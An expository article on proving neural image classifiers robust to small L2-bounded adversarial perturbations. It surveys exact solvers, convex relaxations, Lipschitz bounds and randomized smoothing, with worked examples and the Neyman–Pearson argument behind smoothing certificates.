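# Certifying deep networks against infinitely many L2-bounded perturbations

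## What has to be certified, and why it is hard

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a photograph. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to the input, up to a stated size, alters the label. Interest in such proofs grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that deep neural networks can classify ordinary photographs very accurately and still change their answer after an alteration that no person would notice. These networks pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and for small networks a certificate can come from analyzing that arithmetic. For large ones, the main method is randomized smoothing, which replaces the network with its majority vote over noisy copies of the input and certifies the vote.

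An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to produce a wrong label. Here x is the clean input, a list of d numbers, and δ is the perturbation, the list of d changes that the attacker adds to x. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) describe how an attacker can generally take an image that a network classifies correctly and find a δ so small that x + δ looks just like x to the human eye but gets a different label from the network.

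The size of a perturbation δ is measured here by its L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of L2 norm 1.0 can move one value all the way from black to white. Cohen and colleagues calculate that it can instead move ten pixels by 80 of the usual 255 steps, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8.

Now fix a limit R. The perturbations with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R are the admissible ones, and the points x + δ that they produce fill the L2 ball of radius R around x. A certificate at radius R for a classifier g is a proof of this statement:

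for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R, g(x + δ) = g(x).

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, treat a certificate as a yes-or-no procedure. A yes guarantees that the prediction is stable, but the procedure may also return a no for a stable prediction if it is too weak to prove this. They assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, its parameters and the clean input, and lacks only the random noise that the defender draws anew for each query.

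A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" has a valid certificate of any radius at every input. A deployed system can only certify around the input it receives, which may already be perturbed. Because L2 distance is symmetric, a certificate of radius R at the received input also covers the clean input whenever the perturbation is no larger than R.

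A successful attack proves that a classifier is not robust, because one bad δ refutes a statement about every δ. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because it shows only that one search procedure, with its particular starting points and step sizes, did not find a bad δ, and a better procedure may. Cohen and colleagues cite several defences that looked robust until stronger attacks broke them. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022), a paper on classifiers that return several labels at once, mentions a research group that used known relations among the labels to make a classifier more robust, then broke its own defence with an attack that exploited the same relations.

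There are infinitely many admissible perturbations, so they cannot be tested one by one. They are all small, however, and this limit on their size eventually makes a proof possible.

Digital images store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker can use only finitely many perturbations, but there are still too many to check one by one. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. Changing each value by at most two steps gives a perturbation with L2 norm below 0.44 when values are scaled to [0, 1]. Each value has up to five options (fewer near 0 and 255), so there are up to 5^3072 such perturbations, a number with more than 2,100 digits.

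### Checking points leaves gaps

Suppose a verifier picks test points so that every point of the ball of radius R lies within R/2 of one of them. Balls of radius R/2 around the test points then cover the whole ball. Halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2^d, so the cover needs at least 2^d small balls. That means at least four test points in the plane, 2^3072 (about 10^925) for a CIFAR-10 image, and more than 10^45,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. R/2 is still a coarse spacing, and reducing it to R/10 takes at least 10^d points.

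The labels at the test points do not constrain the labels between them, which is a worse problem than the number of points. A network can return "dog" at every test point and "cat" in a small region that contains none of them.

A limit on how fast the network's scores can change closes the gaps between test points. Let the margin m at a point be the score that the network computes for its chosen label minus the score of the runner-up. Suppose the margin cannot change by more than L per unit of distance (L is called a Lipschitz constant). Then a margin of m at a test point x guarantees the label at every distance below m/L from x. If L is small enough, testing x alone is sufficient, but without any such limit, even a very fine grid of test points is not. The hard part is finding a useful L for a deep network, and much of the work of 2017 and 2018 on analysing the network itself went into limits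 of this kind.

High dimension makes verification harder, but *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is hard even when the input is a single number between 0 and 1. The networks in the proof have layers only four units wide and use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Deciding whether the output of such a network stays at or above ½ on the whole interval is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

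On a line segment, the difficulty comes from the network's depth rather than the number of test points, which is small at any reasonable spacing. Successive layers can fold the interval, and each fold can double the number of bends in the output's graph, so a dip below ½ can be exponentially narrow. Asking for less precision does not help much, since *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* also proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish a network whose minimum is exactly 0 from one whose minimum is nearly m/8, where m is now a whole number supplied with the network. The class coNP also fits the asymmetry of attacks, because the point where the output dips is a short proof of a "no", while no short proof is known that works for every "yes".

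### A probability without a formula

Randomized smoothing proves robustness for a smoothed classifier g built from the ordinary network, rather than for the network itself. The network serves as the base classifier f, which takes an input and returns a label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise ε is added to the input. The noise in each coordinate is an independent normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise level. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, far larger than the perturbations δ it guards against, which have length 0.5 or 1. Cohen and colleagues describe the large random changes as drowning out the small deliberate one.

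For each label i, the clean label probability is

p_i = Pr( f(x + ε) = i ),

and g(x) is the label with the largest p_i. The attacker moves the input to x + δ, and the adversarial label probability is

p_i* = Pr( f(x + δ + ε) = i ).

The prediction g(x + δ) is the label i with the largest p_i*. So if g returns label A on the clean input, a certificate for g must show that p_A* exceeds p_j* for every other label j and every admissible δ.

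To see what kind of quantity p_i* is, collect all the inputs z to which f gives label i. They form the decision region of i. The noisy input x + δ + ε is a Gaussian random point centred at x + δ, and p_i* is the share of that Gaussian which falls inside the region:

p_i* = ∫ over {z : f(z) = i} of (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · exp( −‖z − x − δ‖₂² / (2σ²) ) dz.

The integrand is harmless, a textbook density that anyone can evaluate at any z. The difficulty sits in the region of integration.

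The integral has a simple formula for some regions. If f returns label i exactly where w·z + b ≥ 0, the region is a half-space and p_i = Φ( (w·x + b) / (σ‖w‖₂) ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A box with sides parallel to the axes is also easy, because its probability is a product of one-dimensional terms. But the decision region of a deep ReLU network is made up of flat-sided pieces, whose number can grow exponentially with depth, and no general formula gives the Gaussian probability of such a shape.

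*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) tries to fill the region with boxes. Its algorithm starts with one box that contains the whole input space and computes limits on the network's output over that box. If the output certainly has the desired property there, the algorithm adds the box's probability to a lower bound on the probability that the property holds. If the output certainly lacks the property, it subtracts the box's probability from an upper bound. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats. Both bounds hold with certainty at every stage, and under mild conditions they converge.

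The algorithm works for small inputs. On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, it solved seven of the eight instances of Boetius and colleagues' most demanding benchmark within an hour. But their test problems have only one to eight input variables. Cutting each axis of a CIFAR-10 image once produces 2^3072 boxes, the same unmanageable number as before.

Better engineering will probably not remove the obstacle in general. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that counting the inputs on which a network violates a safety property is #P-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in #P, a class of counting problems whose standard example is counting the ways to make a logical formula true. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one can build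 a network from a formula so that its output is positive exactly on the inputs that encode an assignment that makes the formula true. Measuring that set of inputs therefore amounts to counting the assignments.

These results assume uniformly distributed inputs, whereas smoothing uses Gaussian noise, but a short construction shows that the hardness carries over. It starts from a formula that joins clauses by "and", where each clause joins variables or their negations by "or". Each variable j gets a coordinate z_j, which is positive when the variable is true. A clause's value is the largest of its terms, z_j for a plain variable and −z_j for a negated one, and the output is the smallest clause value. A ReLU network can compute these maxima and minima exactly, and the output is positive exactly when the signs of z satisfy the formula. Gaussian noise centred at the origin makes all 2^n sign patterns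 of n variables equally likely, so the probability of a positive output is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. A method that computes label probabilities exactly could therefore be used to count satisfying assignments.

Jia and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the base classifier f and the "continuity of the isotropic Gaussian noise" (isotropic means equally strong in every direction). Continuity here describes the noise distribution, not f. Because Gaussian noise ranges over a continuum of values, each label probability p_i is an integral, whereas noise with finitely many outcomes would give a sum. The scores inside a network vary continuously with the input, but the label that f returns is constant within each decision region and jumps at the boundary. Averaging over the noise turns those jumps into gradual changes in p_i.

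Continuous noise alone does not make the calculation hard. With a flat boundary, one evaluation of Φ gives the answer even though the noise is continuous. Discrete noise would not help either. If it flipped each of 3,072 bits at random, the sum would be finite but have 2^3072 terms.

### An infinite search over unknown values

Jia and colleagues meet both difficulties in a slightly more general setting. Their base classifier returns a set of k′ labels, p_i is the probability that label i is in that set, and the smoothed classifier returns the k labels with the largest p_i. They want to prove that at least e of an image's true labels stay among those k under every admissible perturbation. (With k′ = k = 1 and one true label, this is the ordinary problem again; the theorem for several labels came in 2022.) They write X = x + ε for the clean noisy input and Y = x + δ + ε for the attacked one,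 and name two obstacles:

1. The perturbation δ can be anything with L2 norm at most R, and so has infinitely many possible values.
2. The complexity of the classifier and the continuity of Y make the adversarial label probabilities hard to compute.

Either one alone would leave some room. If the attacker had only ten perturbations to choose from, a defender could estimate p_i* for each of them by running f on random noisy copies, and live with a small chance of error. If p_i* had a formula in δ, the infinite number of perturbations might not matter, since calculus often finds the minimum of a formula over a ball. Together they are much worse. In the single-label case the defender has to show that

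min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R of ( p_A* − the largest other p_j* ) > 0,

a minimum over infinitely many δ of a difference between integrals, none of which anyone can evaluate exactly.

A numerical search over perturbations δ cannot provide a certificate. Every δ it tries gives a value at or above the true minimum, so the lowest value found is an upper bound on that minimum, whereas a certificate needs a lower bound. Running the search longer can improve it as an attack, but the result is still an upper bound. Sampling at each trial point also adds statistical error, and the covering count gives the number of trial points needed.

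Jia and colleagues address this difficulty using two facts. First, when there is no attack (δ = 0), Y is the same random variable as X, so p_i* equals p_i. Second, δ is bounded, so an attack can move the centre of the Gaussian at most R away from x, and it does not move the decision regions. This means p_i and p_i* are the probabilities of the same unknown region under two Gaussians that are known exactly and overlap heavily when R is small compared with σ. With that overlap, a region that contains most of the first Gaussian's probability cannot contain very little of the second's, whatever its shape. A defender who knows p_i, or a safe bound on it, can therefore bound p_i* for all admissible δ at once without computing it. Between 2018 and 2019, researchers worked out how tight that bound can be.

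## 2017 to 2018: computing guarantees from the network itself

Researchers computed the first certificates for deep networks directly from the trained weights, without adding noise. They treated the network as a known formula and worked out how its output can vary within the L2 ball. Some did this exactly, which can require computation that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Others computed looser bounds, which require less computation.

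Most of this work concerned ReLU networks, in which each linear layer computes h = Wz + b from the previous layer's values z, then passes the result through a ReLU step. Each unit is either active (its input is positive and passes through unchanged) or inactive (its output is zero). Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard software can quickly check whether another label's score exceeds the predicted label's. But different points in the ball can put the units in different states, and n units have up to 2^n combinations of states.

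### Splitting the network into cases

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that searches these combinations without checking most of them. The user encodes the network together with the opposite of the property to be proved, and the solver looks for an input that satisfies both. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region. Splitting on every unit at the start would be infeasible even for the test networks, which had 300 ReLUs each and so up to 2^300 (about 10^90) cases.

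Reluplex postpones the splits. It gives each unit two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after, and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, adjusts the variables, and Reluplex repairs the mismatched pairs one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing that unit's pair five times. It also tightens the upper and lower limits on every variable as it runs, and if those limits make a unit's input certainly positive or certainly negative, the unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The algorithm remains a reference point for newer verifiers such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which is designed for convolutional networks.

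The test networks came from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and had only five inputs. Even so, one safety property took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits to prove on 41 networks, and the solver timed out on four more. Proof time also rose steeply with the size of the region. For one test point, proving robustness took 6 seconds when each input could move by 0.01 and four hours when it could move by 0.1.

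No algorithm is likely to avoid such growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. Like the counting proof described earlier, theirs encodes a logical formula as a network, here with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU is enough to compute

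y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these values over n clauses equals n exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula, so asking whether the output can be n amounts to asking whether the formula has a solution.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and the proof has to exclude those values. Katz and colleagues' expression for this, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), does not exclude them, because for small ε it stays between 0 and ε at every x from 0 to 1, including ½. The theorem still holds, since the proof can use x − max(0, 2x − 1) instead. This expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero allows only those two values. Verification over an L2 ball is no easier than over the box of inputs in the proof. If the network first clips its inputs to the range from 0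 to 1, any ball that contains the box gives the same problem.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, passed the cases to a different kind of solver. A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input h of a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then z = max(0, h) is equivalent to

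z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ h − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the first and third conditions force z to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal h. When l and u have the same sign, the unit is stable over the whole region and needs no variable a. There are therefore at most 2^k cases, where k is the number of unstable units, so tight values of l and u matter more than the total size of the network. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks that each had 4,804 units but were trained differently. One had 121 unstable units on an average image and took 3.5 seconds to verify; the other had 546 and took 136 seconds.

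The largest network they verified was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, had trained it to be easy to certify, and on an average image only about 1,900 of its units were unstable. The solver needed 15 seconds per image and hit its time limit on 0.31% of them. But the network misclassified 73% of the clean test images. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the limit of exact methods at about 100,000 activations, and noted that networks of that size could be verified only if their training had restricted the functions they could represent.

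That record also concerns a different measure of size, the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. An ℓ∞ limit r is a set of linear conditions, −r ≤ δ_j ≤ r for each coordinate j, while the L2 condition, δ₁² + … + δ_d² ≤ R², is quadratic. Tjeng and colleagues handle L2 distance by minimizing the sum of squares to find the nearest adversarial example, which requires a solver for mixed-integer quadratic programs. The quadratic term adds no whole-number variables, so the number of cases stays the same, but each case takes more computation than a linear program. ℓ∞ certificates are a poor substitute for L2 certificates because they guarantee only a small L2 radius. The CIFAR-10 network was verified for changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate, and the largest L2 ball inside that box has a radius of only 0.03.

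### Replacing the reachable set with a larger one

Relaxation methods replace the exact set of scores that admissible perturbations can produce with a larger set that contains it and is easy to compute with. If every point in the larger set gives the same label, then so does every admissible perturbation, and the prediction is certified.

For a single linear layer, nothing has to be given up. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points in the direction of w. Over the ball of radius R, the output w·(x + δ) + b therefore covers exactly the interval

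w·x + b ± R‖w‖₂.

The next layer is where precision goes. Take a network with two inputs, the clean input (1, 0) and R = 1. Its first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both weight vectors have length √2, so each value ranges over 1 ± √2, from −0.41 to 2.41. The second layer adds the two values after the ReLU step,

y = max(0, h₁) + max(0, h₂),

and the label changes if y exceeds 4.5.

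The simplest method, interval propagation, carries only the two ranges forward. Each term can reach 2.41, so the bound on y is 4.83, which is too high to certify the prediction. This bound is loose because h₁ peaks at δ = (0.71, 0.71) and h₂ at δ = (0.71, −0.71), and no single perturbation maximizes both. The strongest attack, δ = (1, 0), brings y only to 4, so the prediction is robust.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, use a relaxation that keeps track of how the units depend on one another. For an unstable unit they replace the bent graph of the ReLU with the triangle

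z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

These are the conditions of the mixed-integer program with the variable a allowed to take any value from 0 to 1. Stable units stay exact. In the example, the upper edge of the triangle gives z ≤ 0.854h + 0.354. Adding the two units gives y ≤ 0.854(h₁ + h₂) + 0.707, and h₁ + h₂ is 2x₁, which is at most 4. So y is at most 4.12, which is below 4.5, and the relaxation certifies the prediction.

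In deeper networks the gap between the two methods can become very large. Wong and Kolter compared them on a small random network with four hidden layers, under ℓ∞ perturbations. The true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85. Interval propagation gave −11.68 to 13.47, about 600 times too wide, while the triangle bound was close to the true range. Larger perturbations also weakened the triangle bound, because they make more units unstable and each unstable unit adds slack.

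The triangles turn verification into a linear program with a variable for every unit, which is still too slow to solve for each image and each rival label. Wong and Kolter avoid solving it by using duality. Every linear program has a companion problem, and any valid solution of the companion, even a poor one, bounds the original. They obtain such a solution from one backward pass through a slightly modified network. The result is a linear function of the input that lies below the margin throughout the ball, and the rule for a single linear layer gives the minimum of that function. Most of their formulas are for ℓ∞, but only the norm in that last step changes for L2.

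### No certificate does not mean not robust

Given enough time, an exact method returns either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example, but a relaxation may return neither. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Wong and Kolter could not certify any test image against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1. A strong attack raised the network's error to 81.68%. The remaining 18% of images had neither a successful attack nor a certificate, and either the attack or the relaxation may have been too weak.

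Training can narrow this gap. Wong and Kolter trained a second network to minimize the worst-case loss allowed by their relaxation, instead of the loss on clean images. Clean error rose from 1.07% to 1.80%, but error under attack was now only 4.11%, and the relaxation certified the correct label for all but 5.82% of the images. Tjeng and colleagues later ran their exact method on this network and found that the true worst-case error was 4.38%. Of the 10,000 test images, the attack therefore missed 27 vulnerable ones, and the relaxation failed to certify 144 that the network classified correctly under every allowed perturbation.

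Networks without such training fare much worse. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the relaxations they compared could certify, at best, less than half the true ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Training this way took a lot of computation, because the triangles require limits l and u for every unit, and computing these means sending one vector through the network for each input coordinate and another for each unstable unit. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network took five hours to train on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times the usual computation. Wong and colleagues reduced the work by sending through a fixed number of random vectors, typically 50, and estimating the required norms from the results. In their benchmark on a single layer, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 units, while the estimate could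 be computed for 4.2 million. Because the estimate is not a guaranteed bound, they use it to guide training and calculate the certificates exactly.

They also report L2 results for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Their best single network classified 61.2% of the clean test images correctly and certified 52.0%. A cascade, which passes each image along a chain of networks until one certifies its own prediction, certified 58.6%. This figure is not a guarantee for the cascade, because an early network that cannot certify x might certify x + δ with a different label, which the cascade would then return.

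### One number for the whole network

A Lipschitz bound is far cheaper, because it summarizes the network in a single number. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, start from a constant L that limits the change in the vector F of all label scores:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

To change the prediction, an attacker has to close the margin m. Suppose the perturbation lowers the top score by s and raises a rival's by t. Both changes are part of the change in F, so s² + t² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂². Under that limit, s + t is largest when s = t, and then equals √2·L‖δ‖₂. The prediction is therefore safe whenever

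‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2·L).

(The √2 was absent from the earlier formula m/L because L there limited the margin itself.)

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so its constant is 1. For a network with ten linear layers of spectral norm 2, this gives L = 2^10 = 1,024. A margin of 5 then certifies a radius of 5/(1.414 × 1,024), or about 0.0035, which is less than the 0.0039 needed to change one colour value of one pixel by a single step.

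The product is usually much too large. It would be accurate only if each layer's output changed in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and no inactive unit blocked any of the change. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed an L about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the perturbations found by an attack had a median length of 0.97.

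Training helped a great deal here too. Tsuzuku and colleagues added √2·cL to the score of every wrong label during training, so that the loss was low only when the margin was large enough to certify a radius c. The median certified radius on MNIST rose to 1.02, and the attack needed perturbations only about 1.7 times as long as the certified radius. The extra computation was roughly that of adding one image to each training batch.

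The gains were smaller on a harder task. A 16-layer network that reads house numbers from photographs had a median certified radius of 0.029 and a clean accuracy of 96%. Changing the architecture and training raised the radius above 0.08 but lowered accuracy to 86%. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that when c is very large, the best network is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

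### Why these methods stopped short of ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. Networks typically process them at 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528, about 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image. Exact solvers had handled their largest networks only because nearly all the units were stable, and training for that stability had already severely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wong and Kolter called their method "completely infeasible" for ImageNet because it sends a separate vector through the network for every coordinate. Random projections reduced this computation during training, but Wong and colleagues still did not scale the method beyond CIFAR-10.

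Computing a Lipschitz bound for a network of that size would have been feasible, but the bound would have guaranteed very little. In a plain network of fifty layers, even a modest spectral norm of 1.2 per layer gives a product of about 9,100, so a margin of 5 certifies a radius of only 0.0004. Training can lower the norms, but this makes the network less able to distinguish a thousand labels.

Many of the methods also depended on the architecture, so each new type of layer needed its own derivation. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues surveyed the field and found no certificate of this kind that had proved feasible on full-resolution ImageNet. Deterministic methods have kept improving since then, but the first certificates at that scale came from randomized smoothing, which needs only the labels that the network returns.

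## 2018 to 2019: bounding attacked label probabilities by clean ones

The first certificate for an ImageNet classifier relied on differential privacy, a theory developed to protect individual records in a database. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) noticed that the central definition of differential privacy limits how far a small change of input can shift the outputs of a randomized program, which is most of what a robustness certificate has to prove. They named their defence PixelDP. Other researchers had added noise to inputs before, but without proving any guarantee. Within about a year, two later proofs gave larger certified radii for the same noisy classifier. Cohen and colleagues, whose proof gave the larger radius of the two, renamed the technique randomized smoothing because their proof no longer used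 differential privacy.

### A guarantee borrowed from privacy research

A differentially private program adds noise to its computation so that nobody can tell from the output whether the database contained a particular record. Its guarantee has two parameters, usually called ε and δ. Those letters already stand for the noise and the perturbation, so β and γ replace them below. A randomized program M is (β, γ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs u and v and every set S of outputs,

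Pr( M(u) ∈ S ) ≤ e^β · Pr( M(v) ∈ S ) + γ.

When β and γ are both small, the two output distributions are nearly the same. The inequality applies to every neighbouring pair, so one proof covers infinitely many perturbations.

Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as the database and its pixel values as the records. Two images count as neighbours if they lie within L2 distance L of each other. The program M adds Gaussian noise to the image and then runs the base classifier f. If S contains only label i, the inequality applied in both directions gives

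p_i ≤ e^β · p_i* + γ and p_i* ≤ e^β · p_i + γ.

Two standard results show that M is private. The Gaussian mechanism is the rule that adding noise of level σ gives (β, γ)-differential privacy for all inputs within distance

L = σβ / √( 2 ln(1.25/γ) ),

provided that β is at most 1. The post-processing property is that any further computation on a private output is still private, as long as it does not look at the original data again. Running f on the noisy image is a computation of this kind. The proof therefore never examines f, which can have any architecture and any number of layers.

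Now let A be the predicted label and p_B the largest clean probability among its rivals. The prediction is certified if

p_A > e^(2β) · p_B + (1 + e^β) · γ.

This holds because the privacy inequality for A gives p_A* ≥ (p_A − γ)/e^β. Under the condition, the right-hand side is greater than e^β · p_B + γ, which is an upper bound on every rival's adversarial probability. The parameter γ is slack in the inequality, not the probability that the certificate fails. If the defender knows the clean probabilities, the conclusion is certain.

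The original PixelDP averages the network's scores for each label instead of counting how often each label wins. The same inequality holds for these averages. The mean of a score between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t, and differential privacy limits each of those probabilities.

The noise can also be added after the first layer. The defender then has to bound how much that layer stretches a perturbation and scale the noise to match. The later layers need no analysis, whereas the methods of 2017 and 2018 had to follow a perturbation through every layer. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise after the first layer of a small auto-encoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and fed the auto-encoder's output to Inception-v3, an existing classifier that they only had to fine-tune.

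For fixed clean probabilities, some choices of β certify more than others. Cohen and colleagues solved the condition for distance and obtained the radius

R = max over β of σβ / √( 2 ln( 1.25(1 + e^β) / (p_A − e^(2β) · p_B) ) ),

where β is at most 1 and small enough to keep p_A − e^(2β) · p_B positive. Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. The best β is about 0.94, and the certified radius is about 0.20. At that distance the guaranteed minimum for p_A* and the guaranteed maximum for p_B* are both 0.325. With only two labels this outcome is impossible, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so the bound is clearly leaving something unused.

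### Measuring the change with Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept the noisy classifier but replaced the privacy inequality with a measure from information theory. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α greater than 1, between distributions Q and P is

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_P[ (Q/P)^α ],

where E_P is the average over P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

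The noisy inputs before and after the attack follow Gaussians centred at x and x + δ. The Rényi divergence of order α between these Gaussians is exactly α‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²), whatever the dimension. By the data processing inequality, applying f to both inputs cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the two resulting label distributions is at most α‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²).

It remains to find the smallest divergence at which the winning label can change. Li and colleagues show that the cheapest way to change it is to bring A and its closest rival to a tie while keeping the other labels in their old proportions. This requires a divergence of −log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2G), where

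G = ( (p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)) / 2 )^(1/(1−α))

is a type of average of p_A and p_B. An attack with a smaller divergence cannot change the prediction, so the certified radius is

R = max over α > 1 of σ · √( −(2/α) · log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2G) ).

In the worked case, an attacker has to turn a vote of 90 to 10 into a tie. At the best order, α ≈ 1.47, this requires a divergence of 0.78, which the two Gaussians reach when their means are about 0.52 apart. That distance is the certified radius, and it is more than two and a half times PixelDP's for the same network, noise and clean probabilities.

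The certified radius is still too small because the data processing inequality allows for the possibility that a vote between two labels preserves all of the difference between the Gaussians, when it preserves only part. Li and colleagues suspected that their bound might not be tight, since their classifiers did noticeably better against real attacks than the bound guaranteed. In a later version of their paper, they acknowledge that Cohen and colleagues improved on the bound.

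### The worst classifier with a given clean probability

Cohen and colleagues bounded the attacked probability directly, without an intermediate measure such as β, γ or a divergence. Suppose the defender knows only that f returns label A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p. Many classifiers fit this description, and for a given δ, one of them returns A least often on noisy copies of x + δ. If that classifier can be found, its probability of returning A on those copies is a lower bound for all the others, including f.

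Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, write the bound compactly as

p_A* ≥ min over h in H of Pr( h(x + δ + ε) = A ),

where H is the set of all classifiers h with Pr( h(x + ε) = A ) ≥ p. The real network belongs to H, so its p_A* cannot be below the minimum. They describe smoothing as a black-box technique, since the guarantee holds for every model with the same prediction probabilities, whatever its internals.

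Searching over all possible classifiers is much easier than analyzing a single network, because a classifier in H may give any label to any point, regardless of the labels nearby. As before, X = x + ε is the clean noisy input and Y = x + δ + ε the attacked one, with densities μ_X and μ_Y. The worst classifier is the one whose decision region for A has clean probability p and the lowest possible adversarial probability. Each point z added to the region contributes μ_X(z) to the clean probability and μ_Y(z) to the adversarial probability. The region is therefore built by adding the points with the lowest ratio μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) first, until the clean probability reaches p.

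For two Gaussians with the same noise level, the ratio is

μ_Y(z)/μ_X(z) = exp( ( ‖z − x‖₂² − ‖z − x − δ‖₂² ) / (2σ²) ) = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) ).

The terms quadratic in z cancel, so the ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. The ratio is constant on each hyperplane perpendicular to δ and increases in the direction of δ. With σ = 0.5 and ‖δ‖₂ = 0.5, the ratio is 0.22 at half a unit behind x and 4.5 at one unit ahead of x. The worst decision region collects points from the lowest ratio upward, so it is the half-space behind a hyperplane perpendicular to δ.

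The exact statement is a special case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let S be the half-space of points z with δ·(z − x) ≤ c. For any region D, if Pr(X ∈ D) ≥ Pr(X ∈ S), then Pr(Y ∈ D) ≥ Pr(Y ∈ S).

For the proof, let t be the value of the ratio on the wall, where δ·(z − x) = c. The part that D and S have in common contributes equally to both probabilities, so only the differences matter. Write D∖S for the points of D outside S, and S∖D for the points of S outside D. Every point of D∖S lies beyond the wall, where μ_Y is greater than t·μ_X. Every point of S∖D lies on the near side or on the wall itself, where μ_Y is at most t·μ_X. Hence

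Pr(Y ∈ D) − Pr(Y ∈ S) = Pr(Y ∈ D∖S) − Pr(Y ∈ S∖D)

≥ t · Pr(X ∈ D∖S) − t · Pr(X ∈ S∖D)

= t · ( Pr(X ∈ D) − Pr(X ∈ S) ) ≥ 0,

which proves the lemma. It also holds for a base classifier that makes random choices of its own. In that case each point belongs to D with some probability instead of being simply in or out, and the same steps go through.

Applying the lemma to complements gives an upper bound on the attacked probability of a rival label. Let S′ be the half-space where δ·(z − x) ≥ c, and suppose Pr(X ∈ D) ≤ Pr(X ∈ S′). Then the complement of D has at least as much clean probability as the complement of S′, which is the half-space where δ·(z − x) < c. By the lemma, the same is true for Y, so Pr(Y ∈ D) ≤ Pr(Y ∈ S′).

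Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the general lemma in 1933. It covers the problem of deciding whether a single sample came from X or Y, when the rate of wrongly reporting Y is fixed. The most powerful test reports Y wherever μ_Y/μ_X is high. The worst-case classifier is this test, with A as the answer "X" and the rival label as the answer "Y", so among all classifiers with the same clean probability, the one most vulnerable to δ is also the best detector of δ.

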